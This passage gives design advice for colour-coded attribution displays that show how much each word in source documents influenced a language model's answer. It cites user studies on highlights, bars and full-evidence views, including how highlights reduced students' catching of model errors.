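The arithmetic of scaling alone justifies drawing all answers on one fixed scale, with a second colour for negative scores and a legend that explains the darkest shade, for example as "20 times more probable". If all the scores are tiny, the software should leave the answer white and add a note that no word depended much on the documents. Scores from methods such as AT2 have no fixed unit, so their maps need a warning against comparing shades between answers.

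Readers who want to compare individual words should have bars or printed numbers, because bars removed the one bias that appeared in every study by Schuff and colleagues. Colouring whole phrases or sentences may be enough for finding a passage. This would avoid different shades within a phrase, although Jacovi and colleagues didn't test that display.

The experiments with passages and links support showing the full evidence, already open, beside the claim when readers need to check an answer. This should include passages with little or no colour, since the overlooked third field goal would be in one of them. Any automatic commentary should be limited to the scores unless the software has deleted the words in question and measured the effect.

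Anyone testing a new display should include wrong answers and report results separately for right and wrong ones. With highlights, students caught far fewer of the model's mistakes, which the estimated overall gain of 3.3 points doesn't show.
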